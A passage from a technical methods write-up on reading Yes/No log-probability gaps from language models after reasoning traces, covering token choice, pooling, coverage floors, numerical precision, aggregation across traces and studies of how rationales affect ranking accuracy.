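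One test of the cut reading is to compare it with the answers the traces went on to announce. If the cue brings out the conclusion the model was about to write, the average two-way probability of yes after the cut should, over many traces, roughly equal the share that announced yes. With 100 traces, an average of 0.60 would fit anything from about 50 to 70 announcements of yes. If 85 announced yes, the cut reading would be inaccurate, perhaps because the final sentence contained reasoning or because the cue is biased.

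The cutoff point also needs a rule, since a trace may include "I lean toward yes" long before its end. A second model can find these statements if it is instructed, as in *Reasoning Theater*, not to solve the question, not to treat the mention of an option as support for it, and to reply "N/A" when there is no clear sign of an answer. It makes sense to cut before the final announcement and to flag traces in which the model stated the answer earlier. Deleting every such statement from the middle of a trace would leave a text that the model never wrote.

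It is safest to report both gaps. The gap measured with the sentence is the main result because it follows the model's complete reasoning. The gap measured without it comes from forcing an answer after a slightly shortened trace, and has the weaknesses of that method, but it can show a shift between two conditions when the complete traces all end near certainty. Measuring the gap at many points along the trace serves a different purpose, which is to find when the model settled on its answer.

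### What closed models allow

An experimenter using an open-weight model controls every token of the sequence. With a closed model, the procedure depends on the provider returning log-probabilities at the answer position and letting the user supply a trace for the model to continue.

OpenAI's reasoning models fail the first condition. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, does not support log-probabilities. For the other GPT-6 models, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from their requests unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer the "none" option, but Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not. So no GPT-6 model returns log-probabilities for an answer that follows its built-in reasoning.

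There is a partial workaround for models whose reasoning can be switched off. The prompt can ask the model to reason in ordinary text and end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No", and the experimenter reads the log-probabilities of the token after "Answer:". Zhang and colleagues' model also wrote the cue itself. But the experimenter can't reuse the same trace with a different cue or ending, and the visible reasoning may differ from what the model does with its built-in reasoning on.

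It is wise to send a test request first, because support for log-probabilities varies by model. In a forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users with reasoning switched off got five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when they requested two or more, and calculating the gap between Yes and No takes at least two. GPT-5.4 later returned 20, but its smaller version still failed. Another user reported in *GPT-5.1/5.2* that the log-probabilities came back empty when the request enforced a JSON format, which would rule out using that format to cue the answer. GPT-6 models may behave differently.

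Anthropic's newer models fail the second condition. One would append a cue to a stored trace using prefill, which Anthropic's API reference describes: if the last message in a request is the start of the model's own reply, the model continues from there. Models without prefill return an error, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a software vendor's notice, states that Claude 4.6 and later models do not support prefill. The evidence for Google is thin. Podivin reports in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* getting an error when requesting log-probabilities from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. This does not establish whether Google's own interface offers log-probabilities for current models.

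OpenAI's Decisions API, released in October 2026, returns a probability directly. It runs on GPT-6 Luna and gives typed answers instead of text. According to *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), a true-or-false question about whether a photo shows a damaged product returns a probability such as 0.92. That would correspond to a log-probability gap of 2.4, but only if OpenAI computes the number from two answer tokens and does not adjust it afterwards. A stored trace could be included only as part of the input, so the model would read it as supplied material, not as its own reasoning.

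A probability read without a trace is also a poor substitute for one read after reasoning when the question takes several steps to work out. Duan and colleagues report that, on tasks with exact calculations and probabilities, Qwen3.8-27B got about half of the answers right without reasoning and nearly all of them right with it. They then trained the model to reproduce its post-reasoning probabilities in a single pass. On two hard sets of exam questions, the trained model recovered a quarter or less of the gain from reasoning.

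The full procedure, with a fixed trace and a chosen cue, can't be run on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current models. An evaluator who needs reasoning switched on can still sample many complete replies and count the share of Yes answers, but this doesn't give the gap between Yes and No for any individual trace.

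## Computing the gap from the next-token distribution

With the trace and the cue fixed, one forward pass returns a logit for every token in the vocabulary. Several of these tokens spell "Yes". The experimenter has to decide which tokens count as each answer, how to combine them, and how precise to consider the result.

### Finding the tokens for Yes and No

A tokenizer treats "Yes", "yes" and " Yes" (with a leading space) as different strings, and its vocabulary may have a separate entry for each. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (Jayakumar and Thilak, 2026) lists the entries for two families of models.

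| Form | ID in the Llama 2 vocabulary | ID in the Mistral vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 3582 | 5081 |
| "Yes" | 8241 | 5592 |
| " yes" | 4874 | two tokens |
| " Yes" | 3869 | two tokens |
| "no" | 1217 | 708 |
| "No" | 3782 | 1770 |
| " no" | 694 | two tokens |
| " No" | 1939 | two tokens |

The Mistral tokenizer splits " Yes" into a lone space (token 28705) and "Yes". If an experimenter takes the first token of " Yes" and of " No", both are token 28705, so the gap is exactly zero for every trace. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), in which models judge statements true or false, avoids this problem by starting with five forms of each word, including " TRUE" and " FALSE", and keeping only those that the tokenizer encodes as exactly one token. This filter can leave one word with more forms than the other, for example if " TRUE" is one token but " FALSE" is two. Dropping both forms is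 simplest in that case, provided that neither has much probability.

The tokenizer shows which forms exist, but not which ones the model uses after a particular cue. Jayakumar and Thilak recommend running 100 questions with the exact prompt template, recording the most probable token each time, and adding any answer form missing from the sets. Recording the 20 most probable tokens is better for computing a gap, because the less favoured answer is never the most probable token. The test should use complete sequences of question, trace and cue. The final sets should then stay the same for the whole study.

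Looser synonyms need more care. "Yeah" can only mean Yes, but "Not" may begin "Not necessarily", so counting it as a No would add to No's total the probability of replies that are neither Yes nor No.

### What the wrong tokens do to a result

POPE is a benchmark that shows a model an image and asks whether a certain object is in it. It has three sets of 3,000 questions, and the right answer is yes for half of each set. The sets differ in how POPE's designers chose the absent objects: at random, by how common they are in other images, or by how often they appear alongside the objects in the picture. The last set, called adversarial, might include a question about skis for a snowboarding scene.

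Jayakumar and Thilak ran LLaVA-1.5-7B, an image-and-text model built on Llama 2, on all 9,000 questions. The model wrote no reasoning trace, and they took its most probable next token as the answer. They then compared two readouts. One used only the logits of lowercase "yes" and "no" without a leading space (token IDs 3582 and 1217). The other used the highest logit among the four forms of each answer.

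The model never produced either of the two tokens that the first readout used. It wrote " Yes" 3,893 times and " No" 5,107 times, each with a leading space because the prompt ended with "ASSISTANT:" and no space. The table compares the two readouts by F1, a score that is 1 if the model finds every object that is present and never reports an absent one.

| Question set | F1, two tokens | F1, eight tokens | Share read as Yes, two tokens | Share read as Yes, eight tokens |
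|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.761 | 0.822 | 0.760 | 0.452 |
| Popular | 0.796 | 0.850 | 0.707 | 0.434 |
| Random | 0.840 | 0.871 | 0.644 | 0.411 |

The two-token readout agreed with every Yes the model wrote, but on the adversarial set it turned 924 of the 1,644 written Nos into Yes. The model's No had been right in 660 of those cases and wrong in the other 264. The readout flipped 81% of the Nos where the object was present and 50% where it was absent, so the unused tokens may still partly reflect which answer the model leaned toward. This makes the results look plausible and the mistake easy to miss. A gap computed from these two tokens would probably also be biased toward Yes, but the audit saved only which logit was larger, so the size of that bias is unknown.

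Jayakumar and Thilak also tried the Llama 2 token numbers on four other models. Two of them, a Mistral-based LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, have different vocabularies, in which those numbers stand for unrelated tokens. The eight-token list scored an F1 of 0.00 on both, because it never returned Yes for an object that was present. The two-token list scored about 0.667, the score a model would get by always answering Yes. Token sets derived from each model's own tokenizer scored between 0.80 and 0.92 on all five models.

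The choice of tokens changed the adversarial score by 6.1 points. Six papers report improvements for the same model on this set, and five of them claim a gain smaller than 6.1 points. Jayakumar and Thilak do not conclude that any published gain is false, because none of the six papers describes its readout and because their own tests used LLaVA-1.5 with its weights compressed to 4 bits. A study of Yes/No gaps can prevent this doubt by publishing the token IDs it used and the text each one stands for.

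### Adding the forms or taking the largest

Let Y be the set of tokens for Yes and N the set for No. The pooled gap adds the probabilities within each set before comparing them:

D = log Σ exp(z(v)) over v in Y − log Σ exp(z(v)) over v in N.

Each term is a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. The softmax denominator cancels here as it does for single tokens, so logits and log-probabilities give the same result. For a choice between 2 and 3, *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* combines "2", " 2" and a "2" after a line break, does the same for 3, and subtracts. *alkhder at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) uses the same formula to score True against False for statements about images.

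The exponentials can be too large for the number format. A logit of 21 has an exponential of about 1.3 billion, but the largest number the 16-bit format float16 can hold is 65,504. *TAD* (2026), which pools yes and no tokens in models that process audio, gives the standard solution of subtracting the largest logit u in the set before taking exponentials and adding it back after taking the logarithm. The resulting expression, u + log Σ exp(z(v) − u), equals log Σ exp(z(v)), and no exponential in it exceeds 1.

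The alternative is to subtract the highest logit in N from the highest logit in Y. *RAMP* (2026) includes this version, called surface-max, and a comparison of only the lowercase words, to measure how much capitalisation and spacing matter. Jayakumar and Thilak prefer the maximum because greedy decoding outputs the token with the highest logit. As long as that token is in one of the sets, the sign of the gap matches the written answer.

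When the model samples instead, the chance that it writes some form of Yes is the sum of the probabilities of all the forms, so the pooled gap matches sampling at a temperature of 1. Each form counts only in proportion to its probability, so a form that the model almost never samples adds almost nothing. This answers Jayakumar and Thilak's objection that a sum gives weight to forms the model never samples.

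The two versions can favour different answers. Suppose the logits are 20.0 for "Yes", 19.6 for "No" and 19.5 for "no". The maximum-logit gap is 0.4, and greedy decoding produces "Yes". The pooled gap is −0.24, and sampling produces some form of No 56% of the time. With four forms per answer, the two gaps differ by at most log 4, or about 1.39, and they are nearly equal when one form of each answer has most of that answer's probability. The pooled gap is the better default for a graded measure because it corresponds to a probability, but the maximum-logit gap is the right one to compare with answers written by greedy decoding.

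### A worked example, and why coverage needs a floor

Suppose the forward pass gives the logits below, and every other token has negligible probability. The third column is exp(logit − 22), where 22 is the highest logit. Dividing each value in that column by their sum, 1.431, gives the token's probability.

| Token | Logit | exp(logit − 22) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 21.0 | 0.368 | 0.257 |
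| "yes" | 17.5 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| "No" | 19.0 | 0.050 | 0.035 |
| "no" | 16.0 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| "The" | 22.0 | 1.000 | 0.699 |

The single-token gap is 21.0 − 19.0 = 2.00. The two Yes forms have a total probability of 0.265 and the two No forms 0.037, so the pooled gap is 1.98 and the two-way probability of Yes is 0.88. These values seem to favor Yes fairly clearly, but coverage is only 0.30 and the greedy next token is "The". The model would most likely begin a sentence such as "The agent should", which could continue toward either answer.

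*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) described an early version of this problem. In one example, the model must choose what a human should use to submerge himself in water, and the options include "Whirlpool bath", which is correct, and "Puddle". The model may give most of its probability to "Bathtub", which means nearly the same as "Whirlpool bath" but is not an option, and this can leave "Whirlpool bath" with less probability than "Puddle". Different wordings of an answer split its probability, so a readout that counts only one of them underestimates that answer.

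Listing every wording of an answer is rarely possible, but one can put an upper bound on how much the missing ones matter. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) point out in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that the leading answer can't change if the probability outside the listed answers is smaller than the difference between the top two. If the top two have 0.55 and 0.35, the remaining 0.10 could at most raise the second to 0.45. In the worked example, Yes leads No by 0.23, but 0.70 lies outside both sets, so the model favours No overall if enough of the replies that begin with "The" amount to a No.

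For a Yes/No gap, this condition takes a simple form. Let c be the coverage and p the two-way probability of the favoured answer. The difference between the two answers is c(2p − 1), and the probability outside them is 1 − c. The first is larger than the second when

c > 1 / (2p).

Coverage has to exceed 0.57 when p is 0.88, 0.83 when p is 0.60, and 0.98 when p is 0.51. A floor of 0.90 therefore guarantees the sign of any gap larger than about 0.22. A stricter floor is realistic when the prompt fixes the format of the answer. In *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, the HIGH and LOW tokens together averaged at least 0.999 of the probability for every model and never fell below 0.98, though those models answered without a reasoning trace.

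Guaranteeing the size of a large gap takes more coverage than guaranteeing its sign. If Yes has a probability of 0.9899 and No has 0.0001, coverage is 0.99 and the gap is 9.2. If the remaining 0.01 were all on other ways to say No, counting them would reduce the gap to 4.6. For gaps this large, the experimenter should check which tokens hold the remaining probability.

High coverage means that the model is very likely to give one of the two answers, but that answer may still be wrong. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six older models, without reasoning traces, on three sets of multiple-choice questions. Listing the options in the prompt greatly raised coverage but made some models, such as OPT 30B, less accurate.

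When many practice traces fall below the floor, the most probable tokens usually show why. If they include a form of Yes or No that the sets lack, it should be added. If they are words like "The", the cue needs to change. In the main run, traces below the floor should count as having no valid answer, and the report should include their share for each condition, as it does for unfinished traces.

Some researchers instead combine preference and coverage in one measure, the difference between the two answers' probabilities in the full vocabulary. *Beyond Patching* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network responsible for a task, also reports this difference. It lies between −1 and 1 and shrinks when other tokens take up more of the probability. In the worked example it is 0.23. If the logit of "The" rose from 22 to 23, the difference would drop to 0.10, while the gap would stay at 1.98.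 A reader who saw only the drop could not tell whether the model had moved toward No or just become less likely to answer in one word. Reporting the gap and the coverage separately avoids this ambiguity.

### Answers longer than one token

If an answer takes several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. For " Yes" in the Mistral vocabulary, this is the probability of the lone space times the probability of "Yes" after that space. The answer's log-probability is therefore the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. To get these, the experimenter appends the answer to the sequence and reads the log-probability of each of its tokens, a method known as teacher forcing.

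Pooling can count the same probability twice if one counted string is the beginning of another. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked models 1,989 Yes/No questions about medicine, science and law, then asked again after telling them that another assistant disagreed. For two open-weight models, they scored "Yes" alone, with a leading space, with a trailing period and with a trailing line break, did the same for "No", and pooled the results. They warn that such strings can share prefixes, so the total is a relative score, not a probability.

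Adding the probabilities of "Yes", "Yes." and "Yes" followed by a line break counts some replies twice, because the probability of "Yes" as the next token already includes every reply that continues from it. Suppose the next token is "Yes" with probability 0.80 and "No" with probability 0.20. After "Yes", the model writes a period 50% of the time and a line break 30% of the time. After "No", it writes each 10% of the time. The totals are 0.80 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 1.44 for Yes and 0.20 × (1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.24 for No. The gap should be ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, but these totals give ln(1.44/0.24) = 1.79, only because the model punctuates the two answers differently.

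The solution is to make sure that no counted string begins with another. Wiegreffe and colleagues show that coverage can't exceed 1 under the same condition. The worst case would be a pair of answers such as "I would" and "I would not". Every reply that begins with "I would not" also begins with "I would", so "I would" always scores at least as high and the gap can never favour "I would not". Asking for a one-word answer avoids the problem.

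### Temperature

At a sampling temperature of T, the probability of token v is exp(z(v)/T) divided by a new total, which cancels in the gap:

log P(Yes) − log P(No) = (z(Yes) − z(No)) / T.

Sampling at temperature T divides the single-token gap by T. In the worked example, the gap of 2.00 becomes 4.00 at a temperature of 0.5, with a two-way probability of 0.98, and 1.00 at a temperature of 2, with a two-way probability of 0.73. The pooled gap follows this rule only roughly, because a lower temperature also reduces the share of the rarer forms. At a temperature of 0.5, the pooled gap is 4.00, whereas dividing 1.98 by 0.5 gives 3.96. Coverage at that temperature falls from 0.30 to 0.12, because "The" takes an even larger share.

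The formula also shows how often a model with a given gap in its unmodified logits would answer Yes in ordinary use. At a temperature of 0.7, a gap of 2 becomes 2.86, so the model would answer Yes in 95% of the cases where it answers Yes or No.

Even then, a sampled answer can contradict the sign of the gap. Tang and Lin sampled answers at a temperature of 0.7. When Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer after an assistant described as an expert disagreed, its Yes/No score kept the same sign in 63.2% of cases. Most of these scores were small. The median size was 1.43 when the model changed its answer and 2.50 when it did not. If the score were an exact gap, a value of 1.43 would mean that one sampled answer in nine goes against the favoured word at this temperature. The score still shifted with the disagreement, moving toward the other assistant's answer by an average of 1.68, compared with 0.17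 when the model was only asked to reconsider. These models answered before explaining, so none of the scores were measured after a reasoning trace.

### Rounding in 16-bit formats

Most language models run in a 16-bit number format, often bf16, to save memory. A bf16 number has 1 bit for the sign, 8 for the exponent and 7 for the digits. Seven bits give 128 evenly spaced values between 16 and 32, so logits in that range are rounded to steps of 0.125. Between 32 and 64 the steps are 0.25.

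If the exact logits are 21.05 for "Yes" and 20.98 for "No", both round to 21.0, and the gap becomes 0 instead of 0.07. If they are 21.07 and 20.93, they round to 21.125 and 20.875, and the gap becomes 0.25 instead of 0.14.

Liu and Liu (2026) measured effects of about this size in *Reading Is Not Using*. They added a paragraph about a financial risk to a company's annual report and asked a model to choose between buying, holding and selling. In a 2,000-token document, the paragraph raised the probability of selling by 0.032. Near a probability of 0.5, that is a change of about 0.13 in the log-odds, or roughly one bf16 step. When they later experimented on the model's internal activations and read the output in bf16, different conditions gave bit-for-bit identical effects.

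They recomputed the logits of the answer tokens in float32, a 32-bit format with far finer steps. The experimenter takes the vector of activations that enters the last layer, converts it and the last layer's weights for the answer tokens to float32, and multiplies them. The experimenter also has to repeat any final scaling that the model applies to its logits. Converting the finished bf16 logits to float32 does not restore the lost digits. The recomputation removes only the last rounding step, since the rest of the network still ran in bf16. If the effect is smaller than the remaining error, the whole model has to run in float32, which takes twice the memory.

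Rounding matters little for many readings taken after reasoning, since a gap of 9.5 supports the same conclusion even if it is off by 0.1. Rounding two logits to steps of 0.125 typically shifts the gap by only about 0.05, in either direction, so averaging over traces also reduces the error. The finer recomputation is worthwhile for gaps near zero and for comparisons that reuse the same trace, for example with two different cues. Ties can occur even in float16, which has steps of 0.016 in this range. In a second run of the adversarial POPE questions, the highest Yes and No logits were exactly equal on 8 of 3,000 questions.

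### Differences between runs

The same sequence can give slightly different logits on different hardware or in a batch of a different size. The number of processors and the batch size both change the order in which numbers are added, and that order affects the total because computers round after each addition. In bf16, for example, adding 1 to 256 gives 256, because the next available value is 258. Adding 1 twice therefore leaves 256, while adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258. Graphics processors usually keep running totals in a finer format, which makes the differences smaller but does not remove them.

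*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. The outputs diverged much more in bf16 than in float32. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) offers a software change that brings outputs at different precisions closer together but does not guarantee that they are identical.

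Such differences are most serious while the model is writing, because one changed token changes everything after it. Using a stored trace prevents this, leaving only the small error in the final reading. Liu and Liu fixed the software version, numerical precision and hardware to keep that error the same in all conditions. When they found a fault in the communication between processors, they discarded and regenerated the affected results.

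An experimenter can measure the error by computing the gap twice for each of about 50 stored sequences, once individually and once in full batches. The largest difference between a sequence's two gaps indicates the smallest effect the set-up can detect. The same test would reveal mistakes in how the software pads shorter sequences in a batch, like the one in Reblitz-Richardson's study.

### When a top-k list leaves out an answer

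If a hosted model returns only its k most probable tokens, say 20, and every form of No is missing from the list, the exact gap is unknown. It still has a lower bound, because a missing token can't be more probable than the last one on the list.

Suppose "Yes" has a log-probability of −0.01 and the least likely of the 20 listed tokens has −9.5. If the No set has four forms and none is listed, their total probability is at most four times that of the least likely listed token. Their combined log-probability is therefore at most −8.1, and the gap is at least 8.1. The sum of the listed probabilities gives a second lower bound. If they add up to 0.9999, all the unlisted tokens together have a probability of 0.0001, or a log-probability of −9.2, so the gap is at least 9.2. Both bounds hold, so the experimenter can use the higher one.

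If the list contains some forms of No but not others, the gap has an upper and a lower bound. Counting only the listed forms gives the upper bound, and adding the most probability the missing forms could hold gives the lower bound. If both answers are missing, the sign of the gap is unknown and coverage is too low for a valid reading.

A gap known only to be at least 9.2 should be recorded as a lower bound, not as 9.2. Assigning the missing answer a fixed log-probability, such as −100, would be worse, because the resulting gap of about 100 would depend only on the number the experimenter chose.

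## Combining traces and handling near-certain answers

Ten traces for the nuclear-plant question give ten gaps, and their signs may differ. The model's overall probability of Yes is the average of its probabilities after each trace, where each trace r counts in proportion to how likely the model is to write it:

P(Yes | x) = Σ P(r | x) × P(Yes | x, r), over all possible traces r.

There are too many possible traces to list, but sampling weights them by their probability because likely traces turn up more often. The plain average of P(Yes | x, r) over sampled traces therefore estimates the overall probability of Yes at the temperature and other settings used for sampling. When coverage is close to 1, the two-way probability can replace P(Yes) in this average. Otherwise, it is better to average P(Yes) and P(No) separately and then compute the two-way probability from those averages, so that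 traces after which the model rarely answers Yes or No count for less.

### Averaging gaps gives a different result

Suppose three traces have gaps of +8, +8 and −6. The average gap is 3.33, which converts to a two-way probability of 0.97. Converting each gap first gives two-way probabilities of 0.9997, 0.9997 and 0.0025, which average 0.67. If the model reasons afresh each time, it will answer Yes about two times in three, so 0.67 is the right estimate of its overall probability of answering Yes. That corresponds to a gap of only 0.70.

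The two averages differ because gaps are unbounded, while probabilities stay between 0 and 1. A single extreme trace can therefore outweigh two that favour Yes when gaps are averaged. If the third gap were −20 instead of −6, the average probability would stay at 0.67, but the average gap would drop to −1.33, which is a two-way probability of 0.21. Limiting every gap to between −5 and 5 gives an average gap of 1.67 and a probability of 0.84, but this doesn't solve the problem because the result depends on the cutoff.

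| Question | Summary to use | Value for +8, +8, −6 |
|---|---|---|
| How often would the model answer Yes? | Mean two-way probability | 0.67 |
| How many traces favour Yes? | Share of positive gaps | 2 of 3 |
| How strongly does a typical trace favour its answer? | Median size of the gap, ignoring the sign | 8 |
| By what factor did a change in the question multiply the odds after a trace? | Difference in mean gap between the two conditions | 3.33, minus the mean for the other condition |

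The mean gap suits the last question only when most gaps are moderate, say between −5 and 5. Beyond that range, changes in the gap mostly reflect changes in the log-probability of an answer the model almost never gives.

### Why traces of one question are not independent cases

An experimenter who has 10 traces for each of 50 questions has 500 gaps, but these are not 500 independent cases. Ten traces about the nuclear plant show how the model's answer to that question varies, but not how it would answer the other 49.

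The variation has two parts, within questions and between questions. The within-question variance is the variance of the two-way probabilities across each question's traces, averaged over the questions. The variance of the 50 question averages still contains some noise from the traces, so the between-question variance is what remains after subtracting the within-question variance divided by the number of traces per question.

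If 50 questions have 10 traces each, the within-question variance is 0.09, and the variance of the question averages is 0.049, then subtracting 0.09/10 from 0.049 leaves a between-question variance of 0.04. The standard error of the overall average is the square root of 0.04/50 + 0.09/500, which is 0.031. Treating the 500 readings as independent would give 0.016, about half the correct value, and would make many chance differences look real. Extra computing time is better used on more questions than on more traces per question, since doubling the questions reduces the standard error to 0.022 and doubling the traces reduces it only to 0.030.

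When the same questions appear in two conditions, the experimenter should compute one difference per question and treat those differences as the cases. Several wordings of one question also count as one case. If the formula seems too rigid, the experimenter can use a bootstrap instead, which means drawing whole questions at random with replacement, keeping all the traces of each, and repeating the analysis on many such samples to measure how much the result varies.

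For a claim about a single question, the sample size is the number of traces, and a few are not enough. If each trace ends with a probability of Yes near 0 or 1, and two thirds end in Yes, the standard error of the average probability is 0.27 with three traces, 0.09 with 30 and 0.05 with 100.

The number of traces also limits how extreme a claim can be. If 40 out of 40 traces end with a gap near 10 in favor of Yes, the mean two-way probability of Yes is above 0.999. But the gap measures only how certain the model is once it has written a trace of that kind. Even with 40 such traces, we can't rule out at 95% confidence that the model reasons its way to No about 7% of the time, so the traces support an overall log-odds of only about 2.6.

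### What saturation looks like

Saturation means that two-way probabilities cluster near 0 or 1 after a trace. *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) measured the entropy of next-token distributions on several tasks, including coin-flip puzzles with yes/no answers, and found that written reasoning made the distributions more concentrated.

In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained models to judge whether a passage is relevant to a search query. They converted the logits of "true" and "false" into a two-way probability and ranked the passages by that score. One version of Qwen2.5-7B answered immediately, and another reasoned first. Without reasoning, 11.4% of scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9. With reasoning, almost none did, and 29.0% were above 0.9. When Jedidi and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's reasoning with a stock sentence saying that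 it had finished thinking, 21.4% of its scores fell between 0.1 and 0.9.

With the stock sentence, the model was generally worse at classifying passages as relevant or irrelevant, but better at ranking them. NDCG@10 measures ranking with a score out of 100 that rewards placing the most relevant passages at the top of the first ten. On the BRIGHT benchmark of difficult queries, the model scored 27.8 with its own reasoning and 30.8 without it. Combining several sampled traces per passage helped the reasoning version, but it still ranked worse than the version trained without reasoning.

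Using gaps instead of probabilities would not improve these rankings, since both put single readings in the same order. Storing gaps does prevent ties caused by rounding, since a probability saved to three decimals rounds to 1.000 for every gap above 7.6. But if two passages have gaps of 9.5 and 10.2, the difference may come only from how firmly the conclusion is worded in each trace, and then their order is unrelated to relevance.

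When the model is nearly certain, the gap between the Yes and No log-probabilities can also change a lot without changing the answer. A fall from 12 to 9 is larger than a fall from 1 to −1, but only the second reverses the favoured answer.

### The same model before and after a short rationale

The most direct test of a Yes/No readout after reasoning comes from retail. In *Scored vs. Generated Readouts in Behavioral Language Models*, Kraisingkorn, Pachtrachai and Modecrua (2026) gave models a shopper's history and an offer and asked whether the shopper would take it. In one condition, the model had to answer exactly YES or NO, and they computed the two-way probability of YES at the first token. In the other, the model first wrote two to four sentences of reasoning in the shopper's voice. They stopped it at the marker that closes the reasoning, appended the same cue, and computed the same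 probability. The model's weights and the facts in the prompt stayed the same, so the comparison is between the Yes/No gap before and after reasoning.

The readouts were scored by AUC against records of what each shopper actually did. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen shopper who acted gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one who did not, so guessing gives 0.5. All the models in the table are versions of Qwen3.5-27B.

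| Task | Training of the model | AUC before rationale | AUC after rationale | Loss, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grocery coupons, Southeast Asia (2,000 cases) | None for this purpose | 0.591 | 0.613 | −2.2 |
| | Mixed decisions, answer first | 0.697 | 0.682 | 1.5 |
| | Invented personas | 0.626 | 0.531 | 9.5 |
| | Mixed decisions, with rationales | 0.721 | 0.584 | 13.7 |
| Online shopping vouchers (3,120 cases) | None for this purpose | 0.637 | 0.612 | 2.5 |
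| | Mixed decisions, answer first | 0.664 | 0.580 | 8.4 |
| | Invented personas | 0.664 | 0.519 | 14.5 |
| | Mixed decisions, with rationales | 0.683 | 0.558 | 12.5 |
| Grocery campaigns, United States (2,318 cases) | None for this purpose | 0.786 | 0.747 | 3.9 |
| | This task, answer first | 0.808 | 0.778 | 3.0 |
| | Mixed decisions, with rationales | 0.790 | 0.698 | 9.3 |

Kraisingkorn and colleagues report that the readout without a rationale won 12 of 13 comparisons (sign test, p ≈ 0.003). Two of the 13 were different in kind. One used gpt-5.5, which returns no log-probabilities, and compared a number stated before any prose with one stated after it (0.824 against 0.810). The other concerned shoppers' reactions when a store dropped a product. The model put all 380 shoppers in one category when it wrote its reasoning, while YES/NO probabilities from the same weights reached 0.766. Excluding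 these two, the readout without a rationale won 10 of 11. The pattern is strong, but the p-value of 0.003 is too small because the comparisons share models and shoppers and so are not independent.

### Why the rationale cost accuracy

On the Southeast Asian coupons, 87% of the probabilities from the model trained with rationales were below 0.02 or above 0.98 after the rationale. This saturation does not explain the size of the loss. On the US campaigns, the model with no special training was the most saturated, with 68% of its probabilities at the extremes, but it lost only 3.9 points.

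Each task had one strong predictor, such as how often the shopper had redeemed coupons before. Along with the loss, the coupon scores' rank correlation with that predictor fell from 0.72 before the rationale to 0.31 after it. Only 17% of the rationales mentioned the predictor. Many instead contained a plausible story about a price-conscious shopper, and 19% of the rationales began with one of the three most common openings. Similar rationales led to tied scores. In the model trained on the US campaigns themselves, the rationales kept referring to the campaign's past results, the correlation barely changed (0.74 to 0.72), and the loss was 3.0 points.

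These are correlations across a few models, but Kraisingkorn and colleagues also ran two direct tests on the vouchers. When they changed only the order, the AUC was 0.736 with the decision before the reasoning and 0.649 with the decision after it. Inserting an empty or neutral reasoning block left the AUC at about 0.745, against 0.748 with no block, so it was the content of the reasoning that lowered the AUC, not the format.

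Averaging over three sampled traces recovered only 28% of the loss, perhaps partly because the averages were too coarse. If every trace ends almost certain, the average of three can only be near 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, which is too few values to rank 2,000 shoppers. More traces would allow a finer ranking. As a rough guide, averaging three traces removes two thirds of the sampling variance, so if the recoverable loss shrinks in proportion to that variance, an unlimited number would recover about 42%. The rest would remain because the traces tend to leave out the same predictor.

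### When the rationale improved calibration

Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, shoppers with a score of 0.2 redeem the coupon 20% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure that reflects calibration, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. The model trained on mixed decisions with the answer first had a Brier score on the coupons of 0.469 before the rationale and 0.219 after it. Asking the model for a percentage before any verdict gave 0.149.

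The rationale helped mainly by correcting the overall level of the probabilities. The average was 0.759 before the rationale and 0.213 after it, while 19.9% of the shoppers redeemed a coupon. Giving every shopper a probability of 0.199 would have scored 0.159, better than either readout. Subtracting a constant from every pre-reasoning gap might have corrected the level just as well, and would have left the ranking unchanged.

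Asking for a percentage does not always help. For the model trained on the US campaigns, the pre-reasoning score was already well calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.104, and using the percentage lowered the AUC by 4.6 points.

These results may not apply to other uses of a Yes/No gap. All the tasks were in retail, most of the models had special training, and the rationales were far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models. For the model without special training, the loss averaged only 1.4 points across three results, one of which was a gain. A software change between runs also shifted some AUCs by 0.5 to 2.4 points, though it didn't change the order of the results. "Better" here means better at predicting what other people did. However well the pre-reasoning gap predicts shoppers, it is the wrong measure of the answer the model states after reasoning.

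### A similar loss in document ranking

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, found the same pattern in search, where the model answers "True" or "False" after the cue "Answer:". They tried to remove it with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct labels. This brought the reasoning models up to the accuracy of the direct ones in eight of nine comparisons, but their rankings still trailed by 0.3 to 3.7 points of NDCG@10. They attribute the remaining gap to the reasoning text losing small differences between cases on the same side of the threshold, which affect the ranking but not whether the labels are correct.

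Chen, Liu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write a label, then a rationale, then the same label again. Ranking by the logits at the first label scored 72.7 on one benchmark, and ranking by those at the second scored 68.2. They attribute the drop to the rationale. But the first label was still in the text when the model wrote the second, so the logits at the second label may partly reflect copying.

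Among models without this training, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's score from 67.7 to 58.5 on the same benchmark but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 11.1 to 15.3 on BRIGHT.

### Where reasoning helps

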